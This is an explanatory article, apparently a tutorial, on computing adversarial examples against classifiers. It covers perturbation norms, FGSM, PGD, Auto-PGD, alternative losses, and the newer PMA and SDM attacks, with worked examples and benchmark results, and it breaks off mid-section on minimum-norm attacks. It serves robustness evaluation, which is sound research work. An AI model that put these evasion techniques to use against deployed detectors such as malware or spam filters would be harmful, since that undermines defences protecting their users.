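# Computing adversarial examples by optimisation under uniform and non-uniform perturbation limits

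## What an adversarial example is and how its size is limited

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, an attacker alters the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled it correctly now gives it another label. Outside vision, a malicious PDF can get past a malware detector after its author adds some harmless objects to the file. Security researchers call this evasion because the attacker changes only the input, not the trained model.

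Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. The attacker wants to make the model as wrong as possible while changing the input as little as possible. To solve this, a computer needs numerical measures of both the model's error and the size of the change.

### Scores, loss and gradient

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers called features, and assigns it to one of C classes. The features may be pixel intensities or counts of keywords in a file. The model computes a score f_c(x), or logit, for each class c and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is positive when the model is right and negative when it is wrong.

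A loss expresses the model's error as one number. The usual choice, cross-entropy, exponentiates each score, divides by the sum to get probabilities, and takes minus the logarithm of the true class's probability:

loss(x, y) = −log( exp f_y(x) / Σ_c exp f_c(x) )

Here y is the true class. The loss is about 0.01 if the model gives that class a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. To do this, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient has d numbers, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. The procedure that computes gradients for training can also produce this one, with a similar amount of computation.

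A model with three features and two classes is small enough to work by hand. Suppose it picks the true class whenever the score

s(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ + b

is positive, where b is a constant. This score is the difference between the two class scores, which makes it the margin. Take an input whose margin is 1. A perturbation δ = (δ₁, δ₂, δ₃) moves the margin to 1 + 2δ₁ − δ₂ + 0.5δ₃, and the gradient of the margin is the weight vector (2, −1, 0.5) wherever the input lies. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, count a tie between classes as enough for a successful attack. On that convention the attacker has to take away exactly 1.

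### Two discoveries in 2013

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces early cases to 1988 and credits two 2004 papers with demonstrating adversarial examples against the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found that neural networks are also vulnerable and that gradient-based optimisation produces adversarial examples.

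In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first released in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) started from a malicious sample and repeatedly stepped in the direction that most reduced the detector's "malicious" score. Whenever a step took the sample too far from the original, they moved it back to the edge of the permitted region. Their main target was a detector that counts keywords in PDF files. Removing an object from a PDF without corrupting the file is hard, but inserting one is easy, so they only allowed the counts to increase. Against a linear classifier with its alarm threshold set to flag 0.5% of legitimate files, adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade detection.

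Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) gave adversarial examples their name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign a label of their choosing, and approximated it with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser. They succeeded on every sample they tried, on every network they studied, with changes that were hard to see.

Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations with random noise and found that classifiers are not simply fragile. On handwritten digits, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) left the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still got about half of them right. Perturbations about one sixteenth as large, computed against the model, reduced its accuracy to zero. In a linear score, this difference arises because random changes to many features largely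 cancel, whereas an attacker can choose the sign of every change so that it does harm. For the nonlinear case, they offered only a guess, that adversarial inputs are very rare but lie close to almost every ordinary one.

### Measuring the change

Most work measures the perturbation with a norm, a rule that turns δ into a single size. Four are in regular use, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark that compares attacks under equal conditions, order them by the perturbations they tend to yield, from sparse to dense:

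- ℓ0 counts the features that change at all, however much each one changes. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling δ leaves it the same.)
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute changes.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute change to any one feature.

Two perturbations of the linear example show how much the choice matters. Each brings the margin from 1 to exactly 0.

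| Perturbation δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.3, 0.4, 0) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (−0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second perturbation is smaller under ℓ0 and ℓ1, the first is smaller under ℓ∞, and the two are equal under ℓ2. "The smallest adversarial example" is therefore defined only once a norm is chosen, and the norm should reflect how difficult a change is for the attacker. Biggio and colleagues used ℓ1 for the PDF detector, where it equals the number of keywords added.

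The altered input must also remain a possible input. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255, so every feature of x + δ must lie between 0 and 1. A pixel at 0.99 can rise by no more than 0.01, even if the budget allows more. Under this valid-range constraint, pixels with the same perturbation limit can still differ in how they can change, because black pixels can only brighten and white ones can only darken. Tabular features have their own valid ranges; counts, for example, cannot fall below zero. The linear example has no valid-range constraint, so only the norm limits its perturbations.

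For images, the usual ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures, and 4/255 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A limit of 8/255 lets every colour value change by up to eight of its 255 steps, about 3% of the full range. Limits in different norms are hard to compare, because ℓ2 and ℓ1 sizes also depend on how many values change. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a perturbation that changes each of them by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of about 1.7 and an ℓ1 size of about 96.

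### Two problems, and why failure proves nothing

With a loss and a norm in hand, the attacker can ask either of two questions. A fixed-budget attack asks how bad things can get within a limit ε:

maximise loss(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ in the valid range.

A minimum-norm attack asks how little it takes:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to some wrong class scoring at least as high as y at x + δ, and x + δ in the valid range.

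The size of the exact solution to the minimum-norm problem is the input's robustness radius. Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted version of this problem, in which the attacker also picks the wrong label. Biggio and colleagues posed the fixed-budget problem, with the detector's score in place of the loss. Their reason was that a small shift in the alarm threshold can easily stop a sample that only just crosses the decision boundary, so a sensible attacker uses the whole budget to get the sample misclassified with confidence.

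Solving the fixed-budget problem over a test set gives a defender the robust accuracy, which is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly, at one value of ε. Computing each input's radius gives robust accuracy at every ε, because it equals the share of inputs that the model gets right and whose radius exceeds ε. Liang and colleagues argue for radii for this reason, and consider accuracy at a single preset ε often a poor measure of robustness.

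For the linear example, a computer can solve either problem exactly under the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm, because both problems are convex. In a convex minimisation, the objective is bowl-shaped (dome-shaped for a maximisation), and the permitted set contains the straight line between any two of its points. A method that reaches a point no small step can improve has therefore found the best point anywhere in the set. The problem is not convex under the ℓ0 count, even for the linear example, because the point halfway between a change to one feature and a change to another changes both.

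Both problems are non-convex for neural networks. In the fixed-budget problem, the permitted region is a convex ball or box, but the loss can have many local maxima within it, and gradient ascent may stop at a low one. In the minimum-norm problem, the objective is convex but the constraint is not. The set of inputs that the network misclassifies can have almost any shape, and the network may correctly classify the midpoint between two adversarial examples.

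A successful perturbation proves that an adversarial example exists, and anyone can check it by running the model on it, but a failed search does not rule one out, because a different search method, starting point or number of steps might find one. Robust accuracy measured with an attack can therefore overstate but not understate the true figure, and the same holds for the smallest perturbation found as an estimate of the robustness radius. Proving that no adversarial example exists requires methods that bound the margin over the entire permitted region. Liang and colleagues note that exact solutions of the minimum-norm problem are available only for small cases and restricted kinds of network.

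Biggio and colleagues ran into this in 2013. Their gradient attack easily evaded linear classifiers, but against neural networks it stalled after a few steps on most malicious files because the networks' score was almost flat away from the decision boundary. This made the networks seem far more robust. They then added a term to the objective that pulled the sample towards regions dense with legitimate files, which gave the search a direction where the score was flat. Evasion rates against the same networks rose markedly, so the earlier result had reflected the weakness of the attack.

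### Three things called "non-uniform"

A uniform budget is a single limit, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, that applies equally to all features and inputs. "Non-uniform" can describe three departures from this, which are easy to confuse because they all reflect the idea that some changes are more worrying than others.

Limits can differ between features. *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) replaces the uniform limit with ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω rescales the perturbation. If Ω is diagonal and the norm is ℓ∞, feature i may change by at most ε divided by the i-th diagonal entry. In the linear example, diagonal entries of 1, 2 and 4 with ε = 0.4 give the features limits of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The perturbation (−0.3, 0.4, 0) respects a uniform ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 but breaks this one, because the second feature changes by 0.4 and its limit is 0.2. Off-diagonal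 entries make the limit depend on the direction of the change, so raising two features together may give a smaller ‖Ωδ‖ than raising one and lowering the other. The paper uses non-uniform limits because features differ in kind. For example, malware cannot give up certain app permissions and still work.

The limit can also differ between inputs, so that each input x has its own ε(x). For example, a spammer can hide more extra words in a long message than in a short one. The attack on any single input is the same computation as before, with ε(x) in place of ε. However, an average over the test set has a different meaning, because "robust" no longer refers to the same distance for every input.

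Finally, an attacker may target only some inputs, which leaves the permitted region around each input unchanged. Erdemir and colleagues combine one such choice with unequal feature limits in their training method. They perturb only malware, bad credit risks and spam accounts, reasoning that nobody gains by disguising a legitimate sample as a malicious one. The choice of targets can matter more than the shape of the budget, since a detector with 90% robust accuracy fails every time against an attacker who can pick inputs from the other 10%.

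### What the attacker knows

A threat model specifies what the attacker knows, wants and may change. Budgets set what the attacker may change. NIST's 2025 taxonomy divides attackers' knowledge into three levels. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, parameters and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most send inputs to the model and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker is in between and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters. NIST (2026) released a draft successor on November 9, 2026, open for comment until December 18. The draft still classifies attacks by the attacker's knowledge but concentrates on agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks by taking actions.

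White-box access gives an attacker the input gradient directly, but few real attackers can count on such access. NIST argues that it is still worth studying because it tests a system against the worst adversary. Keeping a model's details secret also gives limited protection. Biggio and colleagues gave a simulated attacker 100 sample files labelled by the PDF detector, but no access to the detector's parameters or training data. The attacker trained a substitute on those files, attacked the substitute, and evaded the real detector almost as often as with full knowledge. Szegedy and colleagues found a weaker form of the same effect in digit classifiers. They computed perturbations against one network, enlarged them to an average size of 0.1 per pixel, and tried them on a second network of the same design trained on entirely different images. The second network misclassified 43% of the altered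 digits, compared with 2.7% under random noise of the same size.

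## Raising the loss within a uniform limit

Over short distances, a neural network's loss is almost linear, and a formula gives the perturbation that most increases a linear function within a fixed limit. Gradient attacks apply this formula once or in many small steps, because no formula solves the problem for the network itself.

### The best single step

Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. For a small perturbation,

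loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + g·δ, where g·δ = g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d.

The attacker cannot change the first term, so the task is to make g·δ as large as possible. Its largest value over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 is the dual norm of g, written ‖g‖\*. With a budget of ε, the largest value is ε‖g‖\*. The best step depends on the norm that limits δ:

- Under ℓ∞, each feature may change by up to ε whatever the others do. Every term g_iδ_i is largest when feature i moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, so δ = ε·sign(g). The gain is ε times the sum of the |g_i|, which makes ℓ1 the dual of ℓ∞.
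- Under ℓ2, the budget limits the length of δ. For a given length, g·δ is largest when δ points the same way as g, so δ = εg/‖g‖₂. The gain is ε‖g‖₂, and ℓ2 is its own dual.
- Under ℓ1, all features draw on one total, and a unit of change spent on feature i gains |g_i|. The whole budget therefore goes to the feature with the largest |g_i|, and the gain is ε times that value. If several features tie for the largest, any split between them does equally well, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) points out.

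These are three cases of a formula for every ℓp norm in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015). The size of the best change to feature i is proportional to |g_i| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2 the power is 1, so the changes are proportional to the gradient. As p grows, the power falls towards 0 and the changes become equal in size. As p falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and the whole change goes to the feature with the largest |g_i|.

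In the linear example, the margin starts at 1 and its gradient is (2, −1, 0.5). With two classes, cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin falls, so the loss gradient points in the opposite direction. A budget of 0.25 then gives these steps:

| Norm | Best δ for ε = 0.25 | Fall in the margin | ε needed to reach a margin of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.875 | 0.286 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.218, 0.109, −0.055) | 0.573 | 0.436 |
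| ℓ1 | (−0.25, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under ℓ∞, the margin falls by 0.25 × (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.875 to 0.125, so the attack fails. Because the model is linear, the step is exactly optimal, so no perturbation within 0.25 per feature changes the prediction.

The formula is only approximate for a neural network. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) shows that the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 steps fall short of the highest achievable loss by an amount of order ε². Halving ε therefore cuts the error to roughly a quarter, which is the main reason to take several short steps instead of one long one.

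### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied the ℓ∞ step to neural networks and named it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε·sign(g)

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient, whereas the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues needed many. Goodfellow and colleagues expected it to work because they thought neural networks behave largely linearly, and a linear score is easy to attack when the input has many features. If a linear model has n features and its weights have an average size of m, the step changes its score by εmn. That change grows with n even though no feature moves by more than ε. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with a limit of 8/255 and weights of size 0.01, the score changes by about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs would typically move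 the score by only about 0.02.

Their tests supported this. A logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%. FGSM is exact for that model, as it is for the linear example. With the same limit on all ten digits, a maxout network, which is nonlinear, had an error rate of 89.4% and an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A limit of 0.25 would be very large for colour photographs, but people can still read the digits because they are almost purely black and white.

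FGSM's weakness is that it moves the full permitted distance using only the gradient at x. If the loss curves along the way, some of the gradient's signs will be wrong by the end. To address this, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). It moves every pixel by a small amount in the direction of the current gradient's sign, clips the result to the permitted range, and repeats. They also used a targeted variant, described in the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017). It picks the class to which the model gives the lowest probability and takes steps that lower the loss for that class.

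The gain from iterating is large. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a standard, undefended ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. FGSM's single step of 16/255 fooled the network on 49.2% of the images, while ten steps of 1.6/255 fooled it on 99.6%.

### Projected gradient descent

The usual iterative attack today is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a paper mainly about training. It is called "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

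1. **Random start.** Draw δ at random inside the budget, for ℓ∞ by picking each feature's change uniformly between −ε and ε. If every run began at x itself, all runs would follow the same path and restarting would achieve nothing. A run would also get stuck at once if the gradient at x happened to be zero.
2. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point x + δ. An attack that kept using the gradient from x would drift to the same corner of the box that FGSM reaches in one step.
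3. **Normalised step.** Add α·sign(g) under ℓ∞, or αg/‖g‖₂ under ℓ2, where α is the step size. This is the best single step for a budget of α. The raw gradient can be thousands of times smaller where the model is confident than near the decision boundary, so a fixed multiple of it would barely move in one place and overshoot in the other.
4. **Projection.** If δ now breaks the budget, move it to the nearest point that respects it. Under ℓ∞, this means clipping each change to between −ε and ε. Under ℓ2, it means multiplying δ by ε/‖δ‖₂. Without projection, the attack would soon report "successes" that are larger than the threat model permits.
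5. **Range clipping.** Clip x + δ to the valid range. Otherwise the result may not be a possible input.
6. **Repetition and restarts.** Repeat steps 2 to 5 a set number of times, then start again from a new random point. Keep any perturbation that changes the prediction. A single run may end at a poor local maximum.

Under ℓ∞, a single clip can do steps 4 and 5 together. With a limit of 8/255, for example, a pixel at 0.99 may take any value from about 0.959 to 1, so clipping to that interval satisfies both constraints. Under ℓ2, the two steps interact. Liang and colleagues recommend clipping to the valid range first and then shrinking δ to fit the norm limit, which always gives a permitted point, though not always the nearest one. The interaction matters more under ℓ1, because a pixel close to white has too little room below 1 for its share of the total change. A separate method, ℓ1-APGD,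 accounts for this.

Suppose PGD runs on the linear example with ε = 0.3, just above the 0.286 that the attack needs, and a step size of 0.2. A random start of δ = (0.1, −0.2, 0.05) raises the margin to 1.425. The first step gives (−0.1, 0, −0.15) and a margin of 0.725. The second would give (−0.3, 0.2, −0.35), but projection clips the last component to −0.3, for a margin of 0.05. The third step, again after clipping, gives (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3), a margin of −0.05 and a wrong prediction. FGSM would have reached this point in one step, since PGD's extra steps help only when the gradient changes along the way.

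Taking the sign in step 3 also works better than some more elaborate rules. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, replaced it with Adam, an optimiser popular for training networks. On one defended CIFAR-10 model, cross-entropy PGD left a robust accuracy of 72.26% with Adam and 70.65% with sign steps, so the attack was weaker with Adam.

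Frank–Wolfe methods do not need projection. They find the point in the permitted region that maximises the linearised loss, which is the dual-norm solution with the full budget ε, and move part of the way towards it. Because the region is convex, every point on the way stays within the budget. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025), the plain version lowered accuracy more than PGD did on all three model types and both datasets. Versions with momentum or other refinements did worse than the plain one, possibly because they changed too few pixels. The comparison did not include the stronger attacks derived from PGD.

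Restarting PGD from different random points made little difference to the final loss when Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 such points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different maxima, in directions from x that were nearly at right angles to one another, but no run reached a much higher loss than the rest. Some of the perturbations had a negative dot product with the gradient at x, so the first gradient pointed away from them. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD.

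Restarts can weaken an attack when the amount of computation is fixed. Xie and colleagues divided 100 steps of their attack between one, two or five starts. On a CIFAR-10 model, robust accuracy was 67.72%, 67.80% and 68.18% respectively, so a single long run was the strongest attack. Mądry and colleagues, however, measured success by cross-entropy, and a higher cross-entropy does not always mean a more successful attack.

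### Which loss to raise

Cross-entropy is a flawed attack objective because it becomes flat when the model is very confident and can rise without bringing the input any closer to a wrong label.

Let p_c be the probability that the model gives class c. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

∇loss = −(1 − p_y)∇f_y + Σ_{c≠y} p_c∇f_c.

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so the loss gradient shrinks as p_y approaches 1. With two classes, it equals −(1 − p_y) times the gradient of the margin. In the linear example, at a margin of 1, 1 − p_y is 0.27 and the loss gradient is about (−0.54, 0.27, −0.13). At a margin of 10, 1 − p_y is 0.000045, and at a margin of 20 it is about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

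A sign step ignores the size of the gradient, so shrinking the gradient does no harm until rounding makes it zero. At a margin of 20, the true class's probability is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which rounds to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, and the true class's term in the gradient disappears. At a margin of 110, the wrong class's probability rounds to zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and because the sign of zero is zero, PGD does not move from its starting point.

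In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) examined a published CIFAR-10 defence. Almost every entry of its gradients was zero, and PGD was almost completely ineffective. They then divided all the model's scores by a constant, trying 10, 100 and 1,000. This cannot change which class has the highest score, so the classifier remained equally robust. But far fewer gradient entries were zero, and PGD found many adversarial examples that it had missed.

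*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of machine learning in vote counting, tested classifiers with a perturbation limit of 255/255. This limit lets an attacker turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy should be zero. An iterative attack on cross-entropy still left one network with 16% robust accuracy, a sign that the attack was missing adversarial examples within the limit.

The other defect, which does not depend on rounding, is that cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability, p_y, whereas the prediction depends on whether another class has a higher one. With ten classes, the prediction is always correct if p_y is above 1/2 and always wrong if it is below 1/10. Between those values, where the loss is between 0.69 and 2.30, the prediction can be right or wrong. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from CIFAR-10. One perturbed version of an image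 had a probability of 30.25% for the true class and 20.24% for the next most likely class, so the prediction was correct, with a loss of 1.196. Another version had 34.74% for the true class but 57.45% for a different class, so the prediction was wrong, even though the loss was lower, at 1.057. An attack that ranks perturbations by cross-entropy would choose the first version, although only the second fools the model.

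Liu and colleagues call such failures "high-loss non-adversarial examples" and report a frequency of 1.5% to 3% on the defended CIFAR-10 models they tested. On a ResNet-18, for instance, a score-margin attack succeeded on 190 images where PGD failed, and PGD's failed attempts had higher cross-entropy on average than the score-margin attack's successful ones.

Several other losses compare the true class directly with the incorrect classes. The attacker tries to raise each of these losses. The table shows their values for a three-class model with scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the first class is correct, before and after multiplying every score by 10.

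| Loss | Formula | Scores 5, 3, 1 | Scores 50, 30, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | 0.143 | 0.000000002 |
| Score margin | highest wrong score − f_y | −2 | −20 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio | (highest wrong score − f_y) / (highest score − third-highest score) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Probability margin | highest wrong probability − p_y | −0.75 | −1.00 |

The score-margin loss is minus the margin, and it does not flatten out as the model becomes more confident. Croce and Hein object that it still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle hide the gradient. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) removes that dependence by dividing the loss by another difference between scores. The DLR needs at least three classes and always lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input.

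Changing the loss made more difference than most changes to the search. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations. The version of PGD that was most often strongest left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the score margin and 50.47% with DLR. DLR was a safer choice than the score margin, which did up to 21 points worse on some models and never more than 5 points better. For models trained against ℓ2 perturbations, the choice of loss hardly mattered.

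Xie and colleagues proposed the probability margin. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two simpler ones:

∇(p_max − p_y) = p_y∇(−log p_y) + p_max∇(log p_max),

where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. The first part lowers the true class and lets all its rivals gain in proportion to their probabilities. The second part builds up the leading rival, and its weight grows as that rival gains ground. The attack can thus begin broadly and concentrate later. The formula does not cure vanishing gradients, though. With two classes the probability margin equals −tanh(margin/2), which is as flat as cross-entropy when the model is very confident. Its advantage shows on adversarially trained models, which tend to be less confident and which Xie and colleagues used for their tests.

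### Auto-PGD: adjusting the step size

PGD requires the user to choose a step size. The attack keeps jumping over good points if the steps are too large, and settles on the nearest maximum if they are too small. Croce and Hein found that PGD's loss stopped improving after a few steps at almost any fixed step size. Their Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows, so the user chooses only the number of steps.

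Each step begins like a PGD step. From the current point x_k, the attack moves by step size η along the normalised gradient and projects, which gives a candidate z. It then adds momentum, a share of the previous movement:

x_{k+1} = projection of x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1}).

Momentum steadies the search while the steps are large. The initial step size η is 2ε, the full width of the ℓ∞ box, so a step moves any feature with a non-zero gradient to one edge of its permitted interval. The early candidates are therefore corners of the box, and the search covers distant parts of it.

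At certain checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve η. The first comes after 22% of the steps, and the gaps between them then shrink from 19% to 6%. In a run of 100 steps the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint of a 100-step run, this means 16 or fewer of 22.
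- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then. This catches a search that is going round in circles, in which many steps raise the loss but none sets a new record.

After halving the step size, the search returns to the best point found so far. Shorter steps explore a smaller area, and without this return that area might surround a point with a lower loss.

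The step-size schedule scales with the planned number of steps. A 1,000-step run keeps its steps large for longer, so its loss rises more slowly than in a 100-step run but ends higher. Stopping the longer run after 100 steps would therefore give a weaker attack than a run planned for 100.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, using three step sizes each with and without momentum, on the same 43 models. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy, 37 with the score margin and 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were models with gradient masking, where PGD did best with an extreme fixed step of 2ε. Average robust accuracy under APGD was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the score margin and 48.53% with DLR. Switching from PGD to APGD lowered the average by between 0.8 and 1.9 points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowered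 it by more than 4.

Choosing the number of steps remains a problem. Liang and colleagues ran APGD for up to 500 steps on CIFAR-10 images and up to 1,000 on images from 100 ImageNet classes. It found its best loss at widely different steps on different images, often after the 100 steps allowed by default in AutoAttack, a standard ensemble built around APGD.

### Two recent attacks on the difference in probability

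Xie and colleagues built the probability margin attack (PMA) by putting their loss into an existing two-stage procedure. In a run of 100 steps, the first 25 optimise only one term of the loss, either raising p_max or lowering p_y, and successive restarts alternate between the two. The remaining steps raise the full difference, p_max − p_y, starting from the point the first stage reached. Within each stage the step size falls from 2ε to zero along a cosine curve, so PMA does not use APGD's checkpoints.

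They tested it on 29 of the strongest models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, with the usual ℓ∞ limits. The table gives robust accuracy for one model per dataset, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. The first four attacks use APGD with different losses.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | APGD, score margin | APGD, probability margin | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
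| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.45% | 71.60% | 71.54% | 71.39% | 70.67% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 48.14% | 43.84% | 43.84% | 43.53% | 42.83% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 56.96% | 56.65% | 56.25% | 54.91% | 54.41% |

On the two CIFAR models, replacing cross-entropy with any of the alternatives gives most of the gain. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, DLR and the score margin help little, and most of the improvement comes from the probability margin. The two-stage procedure then adds 0.5 to 0.7 points on these models.

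PMA takes no longer than ordinary PGD. It took 718 seconds to attack the Swin-B model on 10,000 images with one RTX 3090 graphics card, compared with 766 for PGD with cross-entropy and 22,328 for AutoAttack. Its results were within half a point of AutoAttack's across the 29 models, and slightly stronger on a few CIFAR-10 models.

This speed allowed Xie and colleagues to attack five ImageNet models on a million captioned web photographs, which they estimated would take AutoAttack several months. The photographs have no ImageNet labels, so they counted an attack as successful if it changed the model's original prediction. By that measure, robustness fell from above 59% on the ImageNet test images to below 19% on the photographs. Part of the drop may be due to photographs that fit none of ImageNet's classes, for which the original prediction was uncertain.

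Liu and colleagues released Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM) in May 2026. It also tries to maximise p_max − p_y, but it does so in stages because, they argue, maximising the difference directly tends to end in a poor local maximum. The first stage lowers p_y. The second lowers the probability of the second most probable class while keeping p_y low, the third does the same for the third most probable, and so on. This is meant to stop the probability taken from the true class from spreading over many rivals, so that one of them can overtake it. Each stage starts where the previous one finished, and after the last stage the cycle begins again. A 100-step attack has two cycles of five ten-step stages.

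The main tests used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, two network designs and four kinds of adversarial training. The figures below are for a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and 500 steps per attack. They include every image misclassified under attack, even those the model got wrong beforehand. Liu and colleagues applied the same limit to C&W, an attack built on the score margin.

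| Training method | PGD | C&W | APGD | SDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.55% | 56.28% | 57.28% | 58.79% |
| MART | 48.47% | 53.70% | 49.37% | 54.43% |
| HAT | 46.91% | 50.63% | 47.66% | 52.92% |
| LOAT | 45.10% | 49.28% | 45.96% | 51.04% |

SDM beats APGD by an average of 4.2 points here, and by 3.9 to 4.6 points on the other datasets and the other network. These averages overstate the benefit of SDM's search. On the three newer training methods, C&W also beats APGD comfortably, and SDM leads C&W by an average of only 1.8 points. Attacking a margin is therefore enough to get much of the improvement over APGD.

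SDM's lead also depends on the perturbation limit. Against standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, APGD reached 92.93% to SDM's 92.63% at a limit of 16/255, and it stayed ahead at larger limits. On six ImageNet models at 8/255, SDM led APGD by an average of 1.24 points.

The saving in computation is easier to defend. Liu and colleagues compared AutoAttack and SDM on a single ImageNet model, Swin-L. On one L40S graphics card, AutoAttack took 111.92 hours to reach 70.52%, and SDM took 3.12 hours to reach 70.31%. But SDM brings back some of the tuning that APGD removed. Liu and colleagues found the best division into cycles, stages and steps by trial and error, partly on the same models and datasets as the main comparison, and they warn that new models may need different settings. Their comparison did not include PMA, so it is unclear whether the extra stages improve on attacking the probability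 margin directly.

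## Finding the smallest change that alters the prediction

For a linear model, a formula gives the robustness radius exactly. The best single step of size ε lowers the margin by ε times the dual norm of its gradient, so the margin reaches zero at

radius = margin / dual norm of the margin's gradient.

In the linear example, with its margin of 1, this accounts for the three values of ε that bring the margin to zero.

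| Norm | Dual norm of the weights | Radius | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 0.286 | (−0.286, 0.286, −0.286) |
| ℓ2 | √(4 + 1 + 0.25) = 2.291 | 0.436 | (−0.381, 0.190, −0.095) |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0, 0) |

With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own distance, and the radius is the smallest of them. The nearest wrong class may not be the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 1 is at distance 1 if the gradient of the score difference has a dual norm of 1, while a class that trails by 1.5 is at distance 0.5 if its dual norm is 3.

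A neural network's gradient changes from point to point, so the formula only estimates the network's radius. The misclassification constraint makes the minimum-norm problem hard. PGD can project onto an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball with simple arithmetic, but no comparable formula finds the nearest input that a network misclassifies. Integer programming can find that input exactly for some small networks, but larger ones need approximate methods.

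### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

Szegedy and colleagues avoided the constraint by moving it into the objective. With t as the label they wanted, they solved

minimise c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t) over δ, with x + δ in the valid range.

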